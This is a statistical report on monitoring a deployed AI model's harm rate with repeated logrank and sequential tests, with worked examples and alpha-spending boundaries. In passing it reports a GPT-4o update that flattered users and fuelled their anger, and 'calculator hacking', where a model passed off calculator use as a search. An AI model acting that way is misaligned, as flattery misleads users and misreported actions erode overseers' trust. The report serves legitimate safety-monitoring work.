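# Monitoring the harm rate of a deployed AI model with repeated statistical tests, and what late-appearing harm does to the logrank test

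## Harm events, user time and the logrank test

Companies often change the AI models they run for the public, and any change can make a model more or less harmful to its users. Harm-rate monitoring means counting confirmed harms after a change and testing repeatedly, as the counts grow, whether harm has become more frequent. Most of the statistical methods come from medicine, where trial committees have long had to judge during a trial whether a drug is hurting patients. The usual tool there is the logrank test, which compares how fast events accumulate in two groups. It works best when one group's event rate is higher from the start and stays higher by the same proportion. Harm from an AI model may not follow that pattern, because some harms, such as an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, could take weeks of use to develop.

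The clearest way to learn what a change does is to release it to a random half of users and keep the other half on the old model for a while as a comparison group. Because the split is random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and any later outside events happen to both.

Developers already run small versions of this design, called A/B tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a launch, the company gives a small number of users the candidate model and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o passed these tests, and the users who tried it liked it, even though it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the rollout and conceded that its A/B tests "didn't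 have the right signals". A random split of users helps detect harm only if someone counts the harmful events. By August OpenAI was counting sycophantic answers. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests these were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o.

A comparison group that runs at the same time as the new model largely cancels out drift in the harm rate, because both groups drift. If a developer instead compared harm before and after the change, the drift would be attributed to the new model, whatever its cause. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such drift in 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI researchers tracked across successive GPT-5-series models. At the median, the rate of a misbehaviour varied more during the life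 of one model than it changed from one model to the next, though the kinds that moved most changed more between models. Some of the drift may reflect adjustments that OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions.

A search in December 2026, mainly of documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, found no AI developer that has published a plan for testing harm rates repeatedly under a fixed limit on false alarms. Williams and colleagues came closest. They forecast misbehaviour rates before release and measured them again on live traffic, but they had no randomised comparison group and no rule for repeated looks.

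Their forecasts are useful but cannot replace such a plan. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, which is as large as the increase in harm used in the example below. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2.

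Statisticians have asked for more formal monitoring. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls for "sequential alarms" on deployed models. In medical AI, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want tests with stated error rates, but their proposal covers models that predict diagnoses and risks, not language models.

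### Events, exposure and hazard

A harm event here is a user's first confirmed harm of a specified kind, which must be fixed in advance. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) also advise stating when observation starts and finishes, and preferring an outcome that nobody can misclassify. Death from any cause nearly meets this standard. AI monitoring has no outcome as clear, because a human reviewer or a grading model must decide whether harm occurred. If reviewers do not know which model a user had, their mistakes should affect both groups equally, and so will obscure a real difference more often than they create a false one.

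Only each user's first harm is included, so a user harmed forty times counts the same as a user harmed once. Harm events therefore differ from harmful conversations, which developers' published rates usually describe.

The unit of exposure is the user-week, which is one user exposed to a model for one week, so 1,000 users over four weeks give 4,000 user-weeks, as do 4,000 users over one week. The share of users harmed is an inadequate measure because it ignores time. Clark and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. They call these percentages potentially misleading because they leave out how long patients stayed well before relapsing. The distortion could be worse with AI users, because those who like the new model may keep using it for longer and so have more weeks in which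 to be harmed.

The hazard solves this. It is the rate of harm events at a given time since exposure began, among users still at risk. Users are at risk while they are still on the model and have not yet had a harm event. Ten harm events in a week among 100,000 users at risk give a hazard of one per 10,000 user-weeks. The hazard ratio is the hazard under the new model divided by the hazard under the old one. A ratio of 1.5 means that a user still at risk in a given week is 50% more likely to have a harm event that week under the new model than under the old one.

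The proportional hazards assumption is that the hazard ratio is the same at all times since exposure began. The hazards themselves can change over time, as long as they change by the same factor. Delayed onset violates this assumption because the hazard ratio is 1 until some time after exposure begins and above 1 afterwards.

Many users will leave before anyone sees them come to harm. Statisticians call such a user's record censored, because we know the user was unharmed up to a certain week but know nothing about later weeks. Clark and colleagues list the ways this happens to patients: the study closes, the patient drops out of contact, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. Similarly, for a deployed model, monitoring ends, the user stops logging in, or the user switches to a different model.

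Bland and Altman, in *The logrank test*, count a censored person as at risk in the week of departure but not in later weeks. This uses all the information in the record, but it depends on their stated assumption that censoring is unrelated to prognosis. They warn that violations of this assumption matter most when they differ between the groups. Users who quit because the new model has started to do harm violate it in this way, since most of them would be in one group.

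### The logrank test on five events

The logrank test compares the harm rates of two models one harm event at a time, by checking whether the affected user was on the new model or the old one. *The Safe Logrank Test* (ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) gives the odds for each event if the models are equally harmful: they match the ratio of people at risk in the two groups. When equal numbers are at risk, the odds are even. The test uses only the order of the events and who was still at risk at each one, not the length of time between them.

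A toy case has ten users on each model and five harm events over 20 weeks. Between weeks 5 and 9, one user leaves the new model and two leave the old one. Between weeks 14 and 20, one user leaves each model.

| Week | At risk, new model | At risk, old model | Harmed user's model | Expected events, new model | Observed minus expected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | new | 0.500 | +0.500 | 0.250 |
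| 5 | 9 | 10 | new | 0.474 | +0.526 | 0.249 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | old | 0.467 | −0.467 | 0.249 |
| 14 | 7 | 7 | new | 0.500 | +0.500 | 0.250 |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | new | 0.455 | +0.545 | 0.248 |
| Total | | | 4 new, 1 old | 2.395 | +1.605 | 1.246 |

In week 5, 9 of the 19 users at risk are on the new model. If the models are equally harmful, the chance that the harmed user is one of those nine is 9/19, or 0.474, which is also the expected number of events in the new group. The observed number in that group is 1, so the difference is +0.526. The variance measures how much this difference would vary by chance. For a single event with chance p of falling in the new group, the variance is p × (1 − p), here 0.474 × 0.526 = 0.249. When several events occur in the same week, the expected number is the number of events times p, and the variance gets a small correction that hardly matters in large groups.

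The last step adds up the columns and divides the total difference by the square root of the total variance:

Z = Σ(O − E) / √ΣV = 1.605 / √1.246 = 1.44

If the two models are equally harmful and there are enough events, Z approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A large positive Z is evidence that the new model is more harmful. A one-sided test at the 0.025 level signals harm when Z exceeds 1.96, which happens 2.5% of the time by chance if the models are equally harmful. The test is one-sided because it signals only when there is excess harm under the new model. The toy result of 1.44 is below 1.96, and five events are too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

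Clark and colleagues estimate the hazard ratio by dividing observed by expected events in each group and taking the ratio of the two results. For the same table, that gives (4/2.395) / (1/2.605), or about 4.4. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five events, even though a ratio that large looks alarming. The weakness of the evidence is visible in Z but not in the ratio.

Bland and Altman apply the same steps to real data from 51 patients with brain tumours, 20 with one type and 31 with another. At the first death, the expected count in the smaller group is 20/51, or 0.39. By the last death, the smaller group has had 14 deaths against 22.48 expected, and the larger group has had 28 against 19.52. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Their version of the statistic squares the differences and so loses their direction. We use Z because a developer watching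 for harm needs the direction.

Such a monitoring scheme is judged by its false alarm rate and its power. The false alarm rate, or alpha, is the probability of signalling harm at one or more looks when the two models are equally harmful. A look is one planned analysis of the data so far. A threshold of 1.96 keeps alpha at 2.5% only if there is a single look. Power is the probability of signalling harm when the new model is more harmful by a stated amount.

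### A shortcut for rare harms

When harms are rare and the groups equal, nearly all of this arithmetic drops out. Each event removes one user from a very large group, so the new model's share of the users at risk stays close to one half. Every expected count is then about 1/2 and every variance about 1/4. Write O1 for the total events under the new model and O0 for those under the old. The sum of observed minus expected becomes O1 − (O1 + O0)/2, which is (O1 − O0)/2. The square root of the summed variance becomes √(O1 + O0)/2. The halves cancel:

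Z ≈ (O1 − O0) / √(O1 + O0)

In *The simplest statistical test*, Pocock recommends this formula to readers of medical journals and says he first heard of it from a cardiologist. He derives it differently, from the fact that counts of rare events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of the difference between two counts is therefore roughly their sum. In the toy table, the shortcut gives 3/√5 = 1.34, compared with 1.44 from the full calculation, which is reasonably close for groups of ten.

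The shortcut does better on real trials. In the VIGOR trial, 45 patients on the painkiller rofecoxib had serious thrombotic events, against 19 on naproxen. The shortcut gives Z = 26/8 = 3.25 and a two-sided P value of 0.0012, close to the logrank test's 0.0016. In another of Pocock's cases, which is closer to monitoring, an interim look at a trial of the heart drug moxonidine found 46 deaths on the drug against 25 on placebo. This gave a Z of 2.49 and led to the trial being stopped early. He adds that a proper logrank test is often impossible at an interim look, because nobody knows the last date on which some patients were alive. Developers have less trouble with this, since their logs record each user's last session. They are more likely to have trouble with the delay before anyone confirms a harm.

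Pocock gives three limits on the shortcut. If exposure differs noticeably between the groups, the result is biased against the group with more exposure, because more user-weeks on the new model will produce more harm events there even if the models are equally safe. If events are common, the test becomes too cautious. He also recommends at least 20 or so events in total.

### The running example

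The rest of this report uses one hypothetical case. A developer splits users at random into two equal groups, exposes all of them from week 0, and follows them for 26 weeks with no dropouts. The old model causes 10 harm events a week. The new model has a hazard ratio of 1.5, starting either immediately, after 12 weeks or after 18 weeks. The test is one-sided at the 0.025 level.

| Harm from the new model begins | New model, events per week | New model, expected total by week 26 | Old model, expected total by week 26 |
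|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 15 throughout | 390 | 260 |
| After 12 weeks | 10, then 15 | 330 | 260 |
| After 18 weeks | 10, then 15 | 300 | 260 |

Group size hardly matters as long as the groups are large. With 100,000 users in each group and immediate harm, the new model's share of users still at risk falls from 50% to 49.97% by week 26, so the shortcut is safe to use.

With immediate harm, the expected counts after t weeks are 15t and 10t. Putting these into the shortcut gives

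expected Z = (15t − 10t) / √(15t + 10t) = 5t / 5√t = √t

The gap between the groups grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows with the square root of time, so expected Z is 2 at week 4, 3 at week 9 and 5.1 at week 26. Ter Schure and colleagues quote a standard approximation for Z, which is half the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio times the square root of the number of events. It gives 5.17 at week 26, close enough to confirm the simpler calculation.

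These are averages, and any actual Z will vary around them with a standard deviation of about 1. A developer who looked only once, at week 4, would have roughly a 52% chance of passing 1.96. This chance, the test's power, would be about 85% for a single look at week 9 and more than 99.9% for one at week 26. A developer who can wait will therefore easily detect immediate harm of this size, but five extra users are harmed each week, which is the reason to look early and often.

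### What it would mean for delay to defeat the test

People who worry that late harm "defeats" the logrank test may mean any of three failures, and the evidence differs for each.

Delayed harm cannot raise the logrank test's false alarm rate. ter Schure and colleagues state the hypothesis under test as equal hazards at every event time, so if it is true, the two models are equally harmful throughout and there is no onset to delay. A model that starts doing extra harm in week 12 does not satisfy this hypothesis. A signal against that model in week 6 would be a fluke, but the model would still be harmful. Proportional hazards, often described as an assumption of the logrank test, affects its power but not its false alarm rate. Too many looks at an unadjusted threshold do raise the false alarm rate, whether harm comes early, late or never.

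The logrank test might miss real harm that appears late. Bland and Altman note that the test is most likely to find a difference when the risk is consistently greater in one group. When harm is delayed, events in the early weeks increase the denominator of the Z formula but, on average, add nothing to the numerator. How much power the test loses depends on the length of the delay and the length of the follow-up.

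Someone might also misread a test that works as designed. In the example, Z is expected to be near zero at week 12, just before the new model's harm begins, and a hurried reader could take that for proof of safety. A clear signal can mislead too. Bland and Altman stress that the logrank test doesn't estimate the size of a difference, so a developer will also want a hazard ratio, which the ratio of the two counts approximates fairly well when harms are rare. With a 12-week delay, that ratio at week 26 is 330/260, or 1.27, which averages a hazard ratio of 1 over the first 12 weeks and 1.5 over the other 14. Everyone still using the new model faces the hazard ratio of 1.5.

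## Alpha-spending boundaries for repeated looks

A developer who checks Z every week, and signals harm the first time it passes 1.96, will raise false alarms far more than 2.5% of the time. Every look gives luck another chance to push Z over the line, and one crossing is enough. Armitage and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 1969. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on monitoring clinical trials, gives the usual figures for a two-sided test at a nominal 5%:

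| Looks | False alarm rate, equally spaced looks | False alarm rate if looks shared no data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* points out that a second look combines the old data with the new, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would over separate tests. It still keeps growing, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. For a one-sided test at 2.5%, where only crossings towards harm count, the false-alarm rates are about half the two-sided rates: 7% for 5 looks, 10% for 10 and a little over 12% for 20.

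Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated 50,000 trials of a useless treatment, with 200 patients per group and a look after every 10 per group. They intended a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. Uncorrected P values gave 14.8%, somewhat above the theoretical 12%, probably because the normal approximation is poor with 10 patients per group. A Bayesian rule that stopped when the probability that the treatment was better passed 97.5% gave 13.5%. A properly calibrated boundary brought the error rate back to 2.5%.

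The correction makes the test slower and less likely to detect a real effect. When the treatment worked, the uncorrected test detected it 93% of the time, after an average of 74 patients per group, while the calibrated boundary detected it 86% of the time, after an average of 140. The same correction in a harm monitor reduces false alarms but delays detection, so more users are harmed in the meantime, just as more patients receive the worse treatment in a longer trial.

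### How much two looks have in common

To set a boundary that allows for overlap, a statistician needs to know how strongly the Z values at different looks are correlated. Let S be the running sum of observed minus expected events and V its variance, so that Z = S/√V. Between look i and a later look j, new harm events add S_j − S_i to the sum. If the two models are equally harmful, each new event's observed minus expected averages zero, whatever happened before it. S_i therefore doesn't help predict S_j − S_i, and in large samples, where both are roughly normal, the two are independent, a property called independent increments.

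The correlation follows in two lines:

Cov(S_i, S_j) = Cov(S_i, S_i) + Cov(S_i, S_j − S_i) = V_i + 0

Corr(Z_i, Z_j) = V_i / √(V_i × V_j) = √(V_i / V_j)

With rare harms and equal groups, each event adds about 1/4 to V, so V_i/V_j is the ratio of the two event counts. Dividing each count by the planned total gives the information fraction, t, which runs from 0 to 1. The correlation is then √(t_i/t_j). *Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result for the logrank test and adds that the Z values are jointly normal.

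If the models in the running example are equally harmful, together they produce 20 events a week, or 520 by week 26. Looks at 130 and 260 events have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71. Looks at 250 and 260 events have a correlation of 0.98, so the later one adds little risk of a false alarm. Looks after 10 and 10,000 observations, an example from the University of Washington lecture, are almost independent, so the chance of a false alarm across the two looks is close to its maximum of 9.75%.

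Some statistics lack independent increments. SAS's manual *The SEQDESIGN Procedure* gives the Gehan statistic, a weighted form of the logrank test, as an example and warns against using the procedure's boundaries for it.

### Boundaries for a fixed schedule

The oldest solution, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, sets a very strict threshold for early signals. In the version in the University of Washington lecture, a trial signals at an interim look only if the one-sided P value is 0.001 or less (Z of at least 3.09). The final look uses the rest of the 0.025 total error, which with four looks is 0.025 − 3 × 0.001 = 0.022, or a Z of 2.01. This works for any statistic and any timing because the total error cannot exceed the sum of the errors at each look.

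Awkwardly, it can also give a signal only after the evidence has weakened. A Z of 2.9 at the third look gives no signal, but a Z of 2.1 at the fourth does. It also doesn't suit frequent looks, because a developer looking every week for 26 weeks would use up the whole 0.025 on the first 25 looks and have none left for the last.

In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look, which is 2.36 for four looks. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 boundary falls in proportion to one over the square root of the look number, from 4.05 at the first look to 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02 at the next three. According to the lecture, this is the steepest fall that avoids the awkwardness of Haybittle–Peto.

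Multiplying Z by √t gives a quantity that statisticians call B. Z measures the excess of harm events relative to the noise so far, while B is proportional to the excess itself. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is constant on the B scale, so the test signals at about the same excess of events at any look.

The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries both assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks. A company will violate this assumption if its harm reviews run late or its board asks for an extra report.

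### Spending alpha instead of fixing looks

Lan and DeMets removed this restriction in 1983. DeMets and Lan (1994) write in *Interim Analysis* that experience with clinical trials motivated the method. The developer chooses an alpha-spending function, α(t), which sets how much of the false alarm rate the study may have used by information fraction t. The function starts at 0 and reaches the full alpha at t = 1. At each look, the developer calculates the boundary from this function.

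At the first look, the boundary c_1 is the value that Z passes with probability α(t_1). At look k, the boundary c_k solves

P(Z_1 < c_1, …, Z_(k−1) < c_(k−1), Z_k ≥ c_k) = α(t_k) − α(t_(k−1))

If the models are equally harmful, the left side is the chance that the first signal comes at look k. A study can have only one first signal, so these chances can be added across looks, and their total over all looks is exactly alpha.

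Solving the equation takes a computer, but the steps are simple. Let f_k(b) be the density of B at look k among studies that have not signalled earlier. For the first look it is a normal density with variance t_1. For each later look,

f_k(b) = ∫ f_(k−1)(u) × φ((b − u)/s) / s du, with s = √(t_k − t_(k−1))

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral covers only values of u below the previous boundary, c_(k−1)√t_(k−1). In words, the program discards the studies that have already signalled and adds an independent normal step to the rest. It then moves c_k up or down until the area of f_k above c_k√t_k equals the alpha available for that look. This is where independent increments matter, since without them the program would have to carry forward the whole history of each study.

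Lan and DeMets proposed two functions that are still in common use. For a one-sided alpha they are

O'Brien–Fleming-type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z_(α/2) / √t)

Pocock-type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, and z_(α/2) is the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. When alpha is 0.025, that value is 2.2414. Lan and DeMets chose the Pocock-type formula because Pocock's boundary spends alpha in roughly this logarithmic pattern.

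The O'Brien–Fleming-type formula comes from watching B continuously and signalling when it first reaches a level c. If the models are equally harmful, a path that reaches c before time t is as likely to be above c at time t as below it. The chance of reaching c by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above c at time t, or 2 − 2Φ(c/√t). Setting this chance to 0.025 at t = 1 gives c = 2.2414. *YEAST* (2024), which proposes another sequential test, builds on the same argument, known as the reflection principle.

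Even unlimited looks should reduce power only slightly with this boundary, because the final threshold rises only from 1.96 to 2.24. But in Sokolova and Sokolov's simulation, looking after every pair of patients cut the power of an O'Brien–Fleming boundary to 10%, with a false alarm rate of 4.3%. Those figures look like an artefact, because they nearly match the chances, 9.9% and 4.4%, that the first two treated patients both respond and the first two control patients both don't. In that case the usual estimate of the variance is zero and Z is infinite, so no finite boundary can prevent a signal. A developer can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of events before the first look, such as Pocock's 20.

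### Four looks, worked through

Suppose the developer plans looks at 130, 260, 390 and 520 events, with a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The first look comes at 130/520 = 0.25 of the planned events, so the O'Brien–Fleming-type function uses 2.2414/√0.25 = 4.483. The alpha spent at this look is twice the normal tail probability beyond 4.483, or 0.0000074. The boundary is the Z value with that upper tail probability, which is 4.33.

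At the second look, the function has released a total false-alarm probability of 0.0015. The first look used almost none of it, so the boundary is the normal cut-off for 0.0015, which is 2.96. At the third look, the total is 0.0097. The normal cut-off for that total is 2.34, but the correct boundary is 2.36, because about a third of the false alarms from the second look have dropped back below the boundary by the third and still count towards the total.

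| Events | Alpha spent so far, O'Brien–Fleming-type | Boundary | Smallest split that signals (new to old) | Alpha spent so far, Pocock-type | Boundary | Smallest split that signals (new to old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.0000074 | 4.33 | 90 to 40 | 0.0089 | 2.37 | 79 to 51 |
| 260 | 0.0015 | 2.96 | 154 to 106 | 0.0155 | 2.37 | 150 to 110 |
| 390 | 0.0097 | 2.36 | 219 to 171 | 0.0207 | 2.36 | 219 to 171 |
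| 520 | 0.0250 | 2.01 | 283 to 237 | 0.0250 | 2.35 | 287 to 233 |

Both sets of boundaries agree with published software output. The University of Washington lecture gives O'Brien–Fleming-type values of 4.333, 2.963, 2.359 and 2.014, from the R package ldbounds. *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the R package gsDesign, gives Pocock-type values of 2.368, 2.368, 2.358 and 2.350. The Pocock-type values are very close to Pocock's original 2.361. The O'Brien–Fleming-type values are further from the originals, mainly at the first look, where the boundary is 4.33 instead of 4.05.

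Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, crossing the boundary requires an excess of 46 to 50 events for the new model at every look, while the Pocock-type function requires an excess of only 28 at the first look but 54 at the last.

If the new model is harmful from the start, with a hazard ratio of 1.5, events arrive at 25 a week and the first look comes early in week 6. At that look, the Pocock-type boundary has about a 46% chance of signalling, compared with 2% for the O'Brien–Fleming-type. By the second look, five weeks later, the chances are roughly 82% and 60%.

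Boundaries that are more sensitive at early looks require more events overall. By the half-log formula from ter Schure and colleagues, a single look needs about 256 events for a 90% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5. Four looks need about 260 with O'Brien–Fleming-type spending and 301 with Pocock-type. For three looks, Stata's *gs* manual reports similar increases over a single-look trial, with 1.6% more participants for O'Brien–Fleming and 15% more for Pocock.

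Trial statisticians mostly prefer O'Brien–Fleming, and according to the lecture, Pocock recommends against his own procedure. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) explains that an early stop leaves little information for weighing benefits against risks, so sponsors want to stop early only when the observed effect is large. That is a good reason not to approve a drug early, but a much weaker reason to keep users on a model that seems to be hurting them. There is still a case for saving some alpha for later looks, since harm may start late and reviewers may need a few weeks to apply the harm definition consistently.

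### When looks move or events arrive at the wrong speed

With a spending function, a developer can add, drop or move looks and recalculate the remaining boundaries. In an example from *Spending functions*, a trial planned five looks at up to 881 patients, held the third one late, skipped the fourth and finished at 875. The boundary at the late third look was 2.59 instead of 2.69, and the final one was 2.01 instead of 2.03, because the alpha reserved for the skipped look was still available.

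Two restrictions remain. First, the developer must name a planned total of harm events at the start, to serve as the denominator of t. Second, the results so far must not affect when looks happen. If Z is 2.8 against a boundary of 2.96, adding a look next week because Z was close breaks this rule, since the recalculated boundary assumes that the extra look would have happened anyway.

This second restriction is harder for an AI company to follow than for a clinical trial. Trial data usually go to an independent committee that meets once or twice a year, while a company's harm counts may sit on a dashboard that dozens of employees can open. Checking the dashboard counts as a look if it could lead to a rollback. The simplest fix is to show only the two models' combined count until the scheduled date. A company that can't do this needs a test that permits looks at any time, such as one based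 on e-values.

The planned total number of events is a guess and will usually be wrong. Suppose harm events arrive at half the expected rate, so that only 260 of the planned 520 have occurred by week 26. If the developer still measured t against the planned total, t would be 0.5, the O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would be about 2.96, and 94% of the alpha would go unused. If the plan made week 26 the final look regardless of the event count, the developer can spend all the remaining alpha at that look. The boundary is then about 1.96, because the earlier looks spent almost none of the alpha.

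Now suppose events arrive at 25 a week, and the developer looks on the planned dates rather than at the planned counts. By the third look, halfway through week 20, there are about 488 events, so t is 0.94 and the function has released about 0.021. The final look at week 26 has 650 events instead of the planned 520. The developer can spend the last 0.004 there but must calculate the correlation from the actual counts, as √(488/650) = 0.87. Using 520 would give 0.97 and the wrong boundary. Once a look has spent the full 0.025, the guarantee does not cover any later test.

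A developer may also revise the planned total partway through, provided that the decision depends only on the combined count of harm events. This is allowed because, when the models are equally harmful, that count gives no information about how the events divide between the two groups. An ordinary spending function doesn't allow for extending a study because the split looks suspicious. Revising the total also doesn't restore alpha spent at earlier looks.

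### A looser alpha for harm

The one-sided 0.025 level is a convention with no mathematical reason behind it. In drug trials, it protects future patients from useless treatments. A false alarm about a deployed model is less serious, because the developer can put users back on the old model, investigate and try again. A missed harm continues for as long as the model stays in use.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how a harm boundary can be useful even when nobody expects harm. The trial tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. According to the University of Washington lecture, doctors were so sure the drugs would help that the investigators proposed a one-sided test for benefit alone. The trial's monitoring board added a harm boundary with an alpha of 0.025, half to be spent evenly over the trial and half kept for the end.

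When the board first saw data, in September 1988, there had been 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests in one group and 3 in the other. The planned boundary was not yet in force, but these counts would have crossed it. The board, which had chosen not to know which group was on the drugs, decided to continue. Seven months later the counts were 35 in the drug group and 13 in the other. The logrank Z was 3.22 in the direction of harm (3.18 by the shortcut formula), above the boundary of 2.97.

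By then the board had cut its estimate of the final number of events from 425 to 300, which raised t at that look from 0.11 to 0.16. The signal would have appeared even without this revision, because the boundary under the old total would have been no higher than 3.17. However, an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function would have missed it, since its boundary at t = 0.16 is about 5.5. A developer who uses this usual efficacy boundary to monitor harm would miss a signal like this one.

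For the follow-up trial of the remaining drug, the board raised the alpha for harm to 0.05 and kept 0.025 for benefit. In the running example with immediate harm, the same change lowers the O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary at the second look from 2.96 to 2.54 and raises the chance of a signal at that look from about 60% to 75%.

Whether that is worth it depends on how often the developer changes the model, because each change starts a new study with its own false alarm rate. A company that makes 12 harmless changes a year would expect one false alarm every 40 months at a rate of 0.025 and one every 20 months at 0.05. Both seem tolerable if the response to an alarm is an investigation. At 0.2 there would be more than two false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

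### Testing many kinds of harm

Developers track many kinds of harm. The study by Williams and colleagues, for example, includes 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Testing each kind at 0.025 raises the overall chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks do. If the kinds are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22% for ten kinds and 40% for 20.

The usual remedy is to divide alpha among the kinds of harm, so that ten kinds get 0.0025 each. Sokolova and Sokolov describe the same approach for trials that compare several treatments with one control group. The total error is at most the sum of the shares, however the tests are related. The shares need not be equal, and a developer could reserve half of alpha for the gravest harm. Each kind also needs its own information fraction and boundaries, because events of different kinds occur at different rates.

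The stricter threshold requires more events, but the number needed grows much more slowly than the number of kinds of harm. For a single look with 90% power against a hazard ratio of 1.5, testing at 0.0025 takes about 407 events instead of 256. Going from ten kinds to 20 raises this only to about 451.

The larger delay comes from splitting the events by kind of harm. If the harms in the running example are of ten equally common kinds and the new model makes all of them worse, there are 25 events a week in total but only 2.5 of each kind. A test of the combined count then takes about 10 weeks to reach the 256 events it needs, while a test of one kind takes more than three years to reach its 407.

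A combined test is weak when only one of the ten kinds of harm gets worse. The overall hazard ratio is then 1.05, and the test needs nearly 17,700 events to detect it. A reasonable plan would assign part of alpha to a combined count of serious harms and divide the rest among the few kinds that the change seems most likely to affect.

Another option is to test the outcomes in a fixed order, moving to the next only after a signal on the one before. Cancer trials do this with the time until the disease progresses and the time until death. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* cites a 2010 result that the overall error stays under control only if both outcomes have their own boundaries for repeated looks. The method avoids dividing alpha, but it suits harm monitoring badly because the developer never tests the second kind of harm if the first never produces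 a signal.

*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) proposes a monitor for updated AI agents that tests the harm rate in several user groups after every outcome. With G groups, it allots α/(G × n × (n + 1)) to the nth outcome in each group. These shares add up to α/G over all n, so the total across groups never exceeds α, however long the monitoring lasts. Dividing α this cautiously makes harm much harder to detect, because each later test gets a very small share.

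The monitor compares each group's harm rate with a fixed limit rather than with the old model's rate. With ten groups and an alpha of 0.025, its margin of error after 1,000 outcomes in a group is about 10 percentage points either way. A margin of one in 10,000 would take about 2.5 billion outcomes per group. Much of the width comes from a formula that doesn't account for harms being rare, so the monitor is better suited to common failures in agents' tasks than to rare injuries to users.

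## Repeated looks at incident counts and reports

A developer that moves all its users to a new model at once has no comparison group. It has a count of harm events that grows every week and an estimate of how fast that count should grow, based on the old model. Vaccine regulators have the same problem, because once a vaccine is in general use, nobody is randomly assigned to go without it. They have tested such counts repeatedly since the 2000s, and most of the methods below come from their work.

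### Observed and expected counts

If harm events are rare and independent of each other, their count roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the new model has the same hazard as the old one, the mean count, μ, is that hazard multiplied by the user-weeks on the new model. With a hazard of one per 10,000 user-weeks and 100,000 users, μ grows by 10 a week. If the new model has a hazard ratio of R, the mean count is R × μ.

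The usual test in vaccine surveillance is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares the probability of the observed count c under the best-fitting hazard ratio, which is c/μ, with its probability under a hazard ratio of 1. When c is above μ, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio is

LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

When c is at or below μ, the LLR is zero. The test signals when the LLR reaches a critical value. Monitoring ends without a signal once μ reaches T, a maximum the developer fixes in advance. Wald's original test, from the 1940s, required the user to choose one hazard ratio at the start, and its results depended heavily on that choice.

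Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values for a false alarm rate of 0.05. For T = 20 the value is 3.628. Suppose a rare harm should occur once a week, so that the developer can monitor for 20 weeks:

| Week | Expected events so far | Observed events so far | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
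| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 4.42 |

The test signals in week 5. An LLR of 3.628 corresponds to a Z of roughly √(2 × 3.628) = 2.69 at every look, so MaxSPRT resembles a Pocock boundary with very many looks.

Because the critical value allows for a look after every event, a single harm event in the first 100 minutes would trigger a signal. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring a minimum of three to six events before a signal. With T = 20 and a hazard ratio of 2, a minimum of six raises the power from 92.1% to 94.8% and shortens the average wait for a signal from 6.96 expected events to 6.57. Very early signals no longer use up any of the false alarm rate, so the critical value falls to 3.00, and the example above signals in week 4.

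In the running example, the old model causes 10 harm events a week and the new one 15. For T = 200, Kulldorff and Silva report a power of more than 99.9% and an average wait of 33 expected events, or 3.3 weeks. Detection would be slower with a comparison group of the same size instead of a known baseline, because the group's count also varies by chance. The expected Z after t weeks is 5t/√(10t), or 1.58√t, with a known baseline and √t with two equal groups.

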